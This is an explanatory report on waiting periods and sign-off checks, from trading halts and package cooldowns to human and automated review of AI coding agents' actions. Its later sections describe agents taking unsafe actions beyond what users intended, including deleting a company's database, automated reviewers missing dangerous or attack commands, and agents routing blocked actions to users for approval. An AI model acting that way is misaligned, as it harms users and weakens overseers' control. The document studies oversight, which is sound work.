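After the flash crash, US regulators approved new rules for stopping trading automatically. Trading in an individual share pauses for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a permitted band around its recent average. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. If the fall reaches 20 per cent, the market closes for the day.

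The market-wide halts came into use four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13 per cent level. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. This is weak evidence, because the group was judging its own industry's rules and had no similar days without halts for comparison. Further falls after a halt do not show that it failed either, because the pandemic was a real reason to sell, and investors who had 15 minutes to think could reasonably decide that shares were worth less.

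Pauses in individual shares are much more common, so researchers can compare paused shares with similar ones that kept trading. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath did this with Nasdaq data in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). They found that pauses tended to break price trends and helped prices reflect new information, but that prices then fluctuated more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. A pause may therefore help people find a better price without calming them.

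### Why China suspended its halts after four days

China introduced market-wide trading halts on Monday 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index fell 5 per cent that afternoon, and about seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent. On Thursday the first halt came 12 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day about two minutes after it reopened. The regulator suspended the system that evening, saying it had done more harm than good.

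Many people blamed the *magnet effect*, the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up selling. An investor who needs cash by tomorrow can normally wait for a better price this afternoon. If she thinks the market may close in ten minutes, she has to sell now. Her sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor the same reason to hurry. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that the possibility of a halt can lower prices, make them more volatile and raise the chance of reaching the threshold.

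Part of what happened in China can be explained by the spacing of the two thresholds alone. They were only 2 percentage points apart, while the first two American ones are 6 points apart. If an index moved randomly for the rest of the day after the first halt, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of falling another 2 points at some point before the close, but only about a 5 per cent chance of falling another 6.

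The speed of the second falls is better evidence for the magnet effect, since random movements would rarely cover 2 points in a few minutes. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to end on Friday. In the United States, the 2021 working group found no sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. This may be because the US thresholds are further apart, or because a 15-minute halt is much less frightening to someone who needs cash than a market that closes for the day.

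### Delays too short for people

The stock exchange IEX sends all communication with traders through 38 miles of optical fibre coiled in a box the size of a shoebox. As Ohm and Frankle explain, the journey takes 350 microseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, roughly 570 times as long.

Delaying every order equally does not change which one arrives first. IEX's delay matters because prices from other exchanges reach its own computers without passing through the coil. If a share's price rises elsewhere, a fast trader may try to buy it on IEX at the old price. While her order travels through the coil, IEX raises the price of any sell order whose owner has asked it to follow the market, so she arrives too late to buy those shares at the old price. Orders at a fixed price are not protected in this way. Ohm and Frankle note that high-frequency traders consider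 IEX the unfair party, and IEX does give its own repricing a head start that no trader can buy.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, so when news arrives, a trader who has offered shares at the old price must race to cancel her offer before others accept it. If nine equally fast traders race against her, she loses nine times out of ten. She covers these losses by charging a little more to everyone who buys from her, including people with no special speed or information.

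Budish and his colleagues studied brief mismatches between the price of E-Mini futures and that of a fund tracking the same index. As technology got faster, the median mismatch shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The profit from a typical mismatch stayed about the same, so traders had to spend more on speed to earn it.

Under their proposal, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Orders within an interval compete on price, so arriving first brings no advantage. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than her rivals benefits only if news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens for one piece of news in 1,000. This removes most of the reward for speed, but a faulty order would still go through, as it does with IEX's coil, because nobody reviews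 orders during either delay.

### Waiting to install new software

Most programs rely on *packages*, pieces of code that other people publish in public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Someone who steals a package maintainer's password can publish a malicious new version, and automatic updating tools may install it elsewhere within minutes. *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cites a finding that 54 per cent of JavaScript applications install at least one package within a day of its release. It also lists how long the malicious versions stayed available in five recent attacks.

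| Package attacked | Time available | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | half an hour | May 2026 |
| Bitwarden CLI | about an hour and a half | April 2026 |
| axios | 2 to 3 hours | March 2026 |
| Nx | 4 to 5 hours | August 2025 |
| node-ipc | under a day | May 2026 |

A *cooldown* is a rule that makes an updating or installation tool ignore any version younger than a set age. The engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, Woodruff looked at ten attacks and found that in eight of them the malicious code had been available for less than a week.

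*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which people used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The median release stayed online for 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

Developers tend to choose longer waits. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined early users of the cooldown in Dependabot, a common updating tool. Where projects had set a general delay, it was seven days in 64 per cent of cases. In a conference talk, Tassio (2026) recommended eight days, based on how long people took to detect past malware. The best length depends on how much harm a late update does. Jurković (2026) reports in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's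 a Week Old* that his company's seven-day rule blocked 71 downloads in its first 12 days, and that the ones he checked were all normal releases. If those updates only brought minor improvements, the company lost very little by waiting.

Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule that screens releases instead of delaying them. The installation tool pnpm can refuse a version whose publication records are weaker than those of an earlier version, for example because someone uploaded it by hand instead of through the project's usual automated process. This rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding the missing evidence. It also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of the same legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had uploaded by hand. A one-day wait would have stopped twice as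 many malicious releases without anyone having to tell good releases from bad.

These figures leave out attacks that nobody has discovered, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had been publishing malicious npm packages since August 2023. Attackers could also write code that stays inactive until most waiting periods have passed, but this would not hide it from someone who reads the code.

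A cooldown catches very few accidental flaws. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a median of about 71 months between the release of a vulnerable npm package and the publication of its flaw. If people found such flaws at a constant rate, a seven-day wait would catch about 0.2 per cent of them.

A cooldown can also fail because of how a tool measures age. Nesbitt gives the example of Dependabot's rule for GitHub Actions, small programs that automate work on the code-hosting site GitHub. The rule counts from the date of the code change, not the release, so a version released yesterday can pass a seven-day check if its author wrote the code 100 days ago.

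### If everyone waits

Critics asked whether cooldowns would still work if everyone used them. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson (2026) argues that people who wait rely on others to install the malicious version, suffer the attack and raise the alarm. Woodruff replied that security companies do most of the detecting and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. He added that some people will always want the newest version.

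How well a delay before installing new software releases works depends on who finds the malicious ones. Suppose that only users can find them, and that they take six hours on average if everyone installs immediately. If 90 per cent of users wait a day, the remaining tenth will take 60 hours on average and will find only a third of malicious releases before the day is over. If everyone waits, none will be found in that time. If security companies instead examine every new release and find a malicious one in six hours on average, they will find 98 per cent of them within a day, however many users wait.

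Woodruff's account fits most recent attacks on npm, but one of his ten cases was an important exception. In early 2024 someone hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The back door was available for about five weeks. The engineer Andres Freund found it because he was running a test version of the Debian operating system and wanted to know why logins had become half a second slower. If everyone had avoided new versions, Freund would not have found it.

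Paterson's alternative is an *upload queue*, in which the registry holds each new version for a few days before distributing it. In the meantime, scanners and volunteers could examine the version, and the registry could notify the package's maintainers. If someone had used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish it, she would probably recognise at once that the release was not hers. A private cooldown lacks this check. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Woodruff agreed queues would be better, but thought it hard to take immediate distribution away from developers who are used to it.

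A queue would also need an exception for urgent security fixes. Commenters on Brockmeier's article pointed out that an attacker who had stolen a maintainer's password could use this exception by marking a release as urgent.

### Time locks and the Beanstalk theft

Some financial services run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. People who hold a service's tokens vote on changes to its program, and the program carries out whatever they approve. Many services add a *time lock*, a fixed wait between approval and execution, often two days. Anyone can read the approved change during that time, and customers who distrust it can withdraw their money even if they cannot stop the change.

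Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, normally kept votes open for seven days, but in an emergency a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal after 24 hours. On 16 April 2022 an attacker published a proposal that would transfer the project's assets to the attacker. The next day the attacker borrowed about a billion dollars through *flash loans*, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction, and deposited the money to gain more than two-thirds of the votes. Within that one transaction, the attacker also approved the proposal, took the assets and repaid the lenders. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept nearly $80 million.

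The proposal had been public for a day, so Beanstalk did have a waiting period. But the votes that passed it did not exist until the last moment, and anyone who checked the count earlier would have seen no danger. A delay after the vote would have given users time to see that the proposal had passed and withdraw their funds. The two-thirds rule also failed because it counted votes rather than separate people, and the attacker was able to buy a majority for a few seconds. In the Bybit theft, the attackers instead got past several signers by deceiving them.

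Removing every emergency procedure is also dangerous. In September 2021, an approved update to the lending service Compound contained a mistake that caused it to pay some users far too many tokens. Voters had missed the mistake during both the vote and the time lock. Any correction had to go through the same process, which took about a week, while tokens worth about $80 million were at risk. A safer emergency power would let a small group pause payments but not move money or change the program, so anyone who misused it could interrupt the service but not steal from it.

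### Security patches

A *security patch* is an update that closes a hole in a program. Waiting to install it leaves the hole open, and its release can make the hole easier to find because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what the programmers changed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), cites a warning from Google that attackers use language models to do this.

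Attackers now exploit software flaws much sooner than they used to. *patch fast let it bake*, a security blog, cites estimates by the security company Mandiant that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but about five days in 2023. VulnCheck, another security company, found that 32 per cent of the flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were published. Both figures cover only flaws that attackers used, a small minority of those researchers report. Still, a seven-day wait that was fairly safe in 2018 is now longer than attackers need for many of the flaws they exploit.

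Haste can cause failures too. The US National Security Agency lost an internal network on 17 November 2026. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the director of national intelligence attributed the loss to urgent patching after AI helped find flaws in PHP, a language many websites use. Some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. Microsoft's worldwide outage six days earlier came partly from a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had started installing in the summer. A few days of testing would probably not have revealed that defect.

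Whether to test a patch before installing it depends mainly on how exposed the system is. Suppose a patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $200,000 failure, and a day of testing would reveal three-quarters of such faults. Testing saves $1,500 on average. If an attack through the flaw it fixes would cost $1 million, testing first is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack that day is below 0.15 per cent. The chance may be that low for a computer with no internet connection, but probably not for a public website with a flaw that attackers are already using.

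Makers of updating tools have tried to separate security patches from ordinary updates. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that Dependabot made a three-day wait its default in August 2026, and that it and two other tools can lift the wait when someone publishes a security warning. An attacker might publish a false warning to get a malicious version through. One reader of Brockmeier's article objected that anyone can issue such a warning, and another replied that a false one would draw attention to the release the attacker wanted to hide.

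A company can also install a patch on a few computers first and extend it to the rest if nothing breaks. This takes hours instead of days, and the company chooses whose computers take the risk. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers without such a trial. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not updates of this type. Many of the computers could not start well enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

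## How well people check the actions of AI agents

The 80 per cent catch rate for each of the payment company's reviewers is an assumption. In 2026 several groups of researchers studied how carefully people check AI agents' requests and found much weaker checking than that. The largest dataset comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file.

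### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that people were careless, because if 99 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them.

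A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. The 97 per cent figure covers only requests that reached a person, so it understates how much the agents did without review.

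*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer interviewed for the paper said that reading everything defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

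*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a prompt might name a script without showing its contents, so even a careful user could not have made an informed decision. Because every report involved damage, the collection can't show how often review prevented it.

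### One dangerous command among many

To find out how many dangerous requests people notice, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

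The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Approval fatigue would produce a decline like this, but it can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either. People who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command, those who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

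If the payment company's reviewer did no better than these testers, she would let through 8.6 of each day's 10 harmful changes instead of 2. If she still blocked 5 per cent of the good changes, she would block about 36 good changes for every harmful one, compared with about 6 if she caught 80 per cent of the harmful ones.

People may well do better in their own work. The testers had no projects or customers of their own at risk, so a wrong approval would not have harmed them. Each saw only one planted command, so nobody could learn from a first mistake, and the results don't show whether a few people were vigilant or many were occasionally alert. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

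Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default from 14 August 2026. Its article does not list the dangerous commands, and a different list might have been much harder for the program. The article also omits how many harmless commands the testers or the program stopped, which matters because a reviewer that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that the program still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. Even so, people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the program, and the artificial setting is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

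Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

These percentages don't measure how risky each mode is, because they leave out the sessions that the safety systems did not flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the sessions in the other mode, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. The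 experiment with planted commands is much better evidence.

### What more signatures would add

If people's errors were independent, 15 reviewers like these testers would together stop 88.8 per cent of dangerous commands (1 − 0.864¹⁵). The company would need 16 to match the program's 89.0 per cent, or about 43 if they were as inattentive as the testers were after 50 prompts.

Requiring sixteen signatures would also block much good work. Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent of prompts. If each of the 16 signatories independently refused 3 per cent of harmless requests, together they would block 39 per cent of them.

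A more practical arrangement would require approval from both one person and the program. Anthropic reported that the program stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the program had allowed.

| | Program stopped it | Program allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

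Requiring approval from both a person and the program would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the program stopped alone. If people's mistakes were independent of the program's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the program missed, or 13.6 per cent. They caught 6, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that the program caught. If each tester's decision counts as a separate observation, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

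The person and the program tended to miss the same commands, probably because those commands looked less dangerous to both. Requiring the person's approval raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and somebody would have had to answer every prompt. A person with different information might raise it more.

### Effort that misses the fault

Several independent studies suggest that asking people to pay more attention would not be enough. People tend to accept what an automated system recommends instead of looking for evidence themselves. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, and it can affect even people who are working hard.

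In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and were still highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

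In interviews before the experiment, one person said that they did not "go through much of what it is doing unless it is not working". That habit is reasonable when mistakes cause visible failures, but it doesn't catch an agent deleting the wrong data, because the command runs without an error.

People who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily check its actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Just over half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The figure was 67 per cent among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Code review may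 offer little protection against harmful actions, because a command can delete a database without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It is probably due to some other difference between the two groups, such as the kind of work they do, since hearing about accidents seems unlikely to make people careless. Still, the result gives little reason to think that warnings or training would fix the problem. Developers whose systems could cause physical or medical harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

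Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without careful review, perhaps because a diff gives the reviewer something definite to check. All of these answers are self-reported, and the volunteers who gave them may not be typical. Still, 69 per cent agreed that reading every line could not keep up with what the agents produce.

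### A test in which people did better

People stopped far more unwanted actions in an experiment reported in Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Yan divided 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, into three groups. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for its tasks and seven went further, for example by buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

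| How the group decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The person answered a prompt for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and the person decided the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set four general rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the first group stopped more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers did, while allowing 94 per cent of the necessary actions. One mild case, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, lowered their result because 30 of the 34 people in the group approved it. In the other six cases, they stopped the action 68 per cent of the time.

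Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Yan described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, while Anthropic's testers saw a command. Yan's participants had no other task and took under two and a half minutes on average to answer all 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire. Seven of the 18 actions deserved a refusal, and people look harder for something they keep finding. A rare dangerous command among dozens of routine ones is therefore especially easy to miss. On the other hand, Yan's excessive actions were mostly mild, and nobody could lose real money or data.

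The two results suggest that how many dangerous actions people catch depends heavily on what the screen shows them and how often they have to look at it, and that 13.6 per cent is not a fixed limit on human attention.

### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. This suggests that asking people a few large questions might be better than asking many small ones. A plan is about the user's goals, which she knows better than anyone else, and she sees it before the work begins, when changing direction is easy. In Tsebelis's terms, she can influence the agenda instead of saying yes or no to each item on it.

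But users may reject a sensible plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement, so the rejection rate doesn't show how often they catch a danger. The percentages also count refusals per question rather than per task. If a task involves one plan and 50 prompts, a user would refuse an average of 1.5 prompts and 0.39 plans at the reported rates.

In the second group of Yan's experiment, a model removed eight harmless actions and passed all seven excessive ones to the person, so most of the remaining prompts deserved a refusal. People in this group stopped the excessive actions six percentage points less often than people in the first group. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. A session of 18 actions may be too short for a benefit to appear.

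The third group answered the broadest questions, such as whether the assistant could ever spend money, and did worst. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. When prompted about the excessive actions, they approved 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. This comparison is not quite fair, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category did not see those prompts and might have refused them. A plan for a particular task is also much more specific than a general rule about spending money.

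A plan protects the user only if the agent has to follow it. At PocketOS, Crane could have read and approved a sensible plan for the agent's routine task, and that plan would not have included the deletion. Some part of the system has to compare each action with the approved plan and block any that the plan doesn't include.

Developers already do some of this informally. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they set limits in advance, plan with their agents, watch them work and review the results. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 per cent of respondents wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's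 work during a task instead of only at the end. The survey and the experiment measured preferences, and people may prefer an arrangement that doesn't help them find mistakes.

None of these studies showed one group a dangerous action in a plan and another group the same action in a prompt, then compared how many people noticed it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for roughly this kind of experiment, varying the timing and content of checkpoints and measuring understanding, error detection and fatigue. Ideally, participants would work on their own projects for weeks, with several planted actions each. Researchers would also need to count the good actions people refused, since a long, alarming plan might lead people to reject everything.

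### A program as veto player

Companies are giving automated reviewers the power to block agents' actions, so that agents spend less time waiting for people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer report from Anthropic, says that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Auto mode checks an action in two stages. A quick filter either allows the action or flags it, and a slower stage reasons about flagged actions before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

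| | Ordinary actions blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage makes the reviewer block far fewer good changes but miss somewhat more harmful ones. At the payment company, the filter alone would block 84 good changes a day and let through about 0.7 harmful ones, while both stages together would block 4 and let through 1.7. Using the filter alone would be worthwhile if one harmful change did more damage than losing about 77 good ones. The company might therefore use the filter alone for irreversible payments and both stages for everything else. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the full system could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

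Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. Rogers recommended this kind of separation for two legislative chambers, and it avoids the mistake of the Sydney nurses who told each other the answer. Another checker in the same product, which decides whether the agent has reached a goal, does rely on the agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it neither runs commands nor reads files, so a vague goal such as finishing a project can pass just because the agent claims to have met it.

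A separate reviewer model can still share the agent's blind spots if the two models are similar. In the early version of auto mode, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was closely related to the agents it checked, or even the same model. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Agents that go too far often make the same mistake by treating a vague request as permission. Only the user knows what she meant, so it is worth interrupting her to ask whether she meant to allow the action.

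Vague requests caused far more trouble in an outside test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse, such as cancelling an old job when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and 115 of them (81 per cent) went ahead. Of those 115, 51 were changes to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review because users can normally restore the old version. Auto mode's reviewer let through 70 per cent of the unsafe actions it examined and blocked 32 per cent of the safe ones.

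Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they designed their tasks to be difficult. The agent in their test was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model Anthropic had used for the reviewer. That fits the idea of a shared blind spot but doesn't prove it, because they did not try a reviewer built on a different model. Anthropic has since changed auto mode. Still, their result shows that the 89 per cent from the planted commands applies to clear dangers and not to ambiguous ones.

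Giving the reviewer better information may matter more than changing the model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one of them the command also started hidden code that destroyed a file. A reviewer that read the whole conversation allowed harm in 18 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked the command in 62 per cent of the harmless ones. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the system and showed the same reviewer what had changed. Harm fell to 8 per cent and false rejections to 1 per cent. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, so one program could review the payment company's 1,000 daily changes in less than an hour.

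The researchers were testing their own invention. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so a company can rehearse deleting a file, but not the effect of an email on the person who reads it or of a payment on a real bank account. Outside attackers have also got past automated reviewers. Anthropic's reviewer missed 12 per cent of one firm's simulated attacks before improvements and 7 per cent afterwards.

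Some users therefore keep the riskiest decisions for themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer who goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure, and a manager who doesn't let an agent send messages to other people without approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who chooses to check 20 actions because they are dangerous may be more alert than someone who has to check 200 every day. This would be similar to the nurses who asked for a second check and had fewer errors than those who did not, but nobody has measured whether it is true of people who supervise agents.

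The protection an automated veto gives also depends on whether a person can overrule it. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent often finds a safer way, but it may instead ask the user to approve the action. The action then needs approval from only one of the two, the program or the user, an arrangement Sah and Stiglitz called a polyarchy. Suppose the program stops 8.9 of the payment company's 10 harmful changes each day and refers them all to an employee. If she approves 46 per cent, as Yan's second group did with excessive actions, about 4 of them go ahead. Together with the 1.1 that the program missed, more than half of the harmful changes get through. Anthropic has designed the reviewer to block a few kinds of action even if the user approves them, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who still wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the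 command personally.

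## Delay and sign-off rules for AI actions

Most rules about when an AI agent must wait or ask permission come from the company that makes the agent or the one that uses it. Governments and expert groups have begun to write some too. Few of these are binding yet, and most call for sign-off without setting a minimum wait.

### Two people to confirm an identification

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless the match has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These systems recognise people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Both people who check the match need suitable competence, training and authority. A recital in the Act's preamble allows one of them to be the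 system's operator.

Under an exception that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered "disproportionate" under EU or national law. Police and border officers are probably the main users of remote identification, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect, but only where EU or national law provides for it.

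Checking separately is important here, as it was for the Sydney nurses. Two checkers who look at the same blurred picture may both confirm the same false match, so the second checker should have a different photograph of the wanted person.

The rule is not in force yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, reports that the European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

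Even then, the article may not cover most AI agents. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that agents do not necessarily count as high-risk. To qualify, an agent has to be part of a regulated product or be intended for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would probably fall outside all of them.

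### Approval at chosen points

In the companion report on agents to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people cannot approve every step an agent takes. They recommend "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. This recommendation has no legal force, though more than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the Consensus.

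A framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority calls for human approval when a decision has high stakes, an action is irreversible, the agent behaves unusually, or the agent reaches a limit set by the user. The deletion of PocketOS's storage volume would have met at least two of these conditions, provided the system checking them knew what the volume contained.

Bengio and colleagues also want people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. One practice they describe is an "undo stack", which groups an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. This helps with a database change that fifty later changes depend on, but not with a payment that has already left the bank.

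One proposal is to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But an agent can prove this quickly only for actions it takes often. If an agent makes *n* changes without causing harm, and those changes are typical of future ones, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of harmful changes is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless changes. An agent that makes 800 changes of one kind each day can do this in four days. One that makes ten large payments a day needs 300 days, and the company will probably have replaced the underlying model by then, which restarts the count.

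### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the draft as a 37-page document meant to guide the development of models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

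According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the draft sets four absolute limits: a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. According to THE Journal, a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules.

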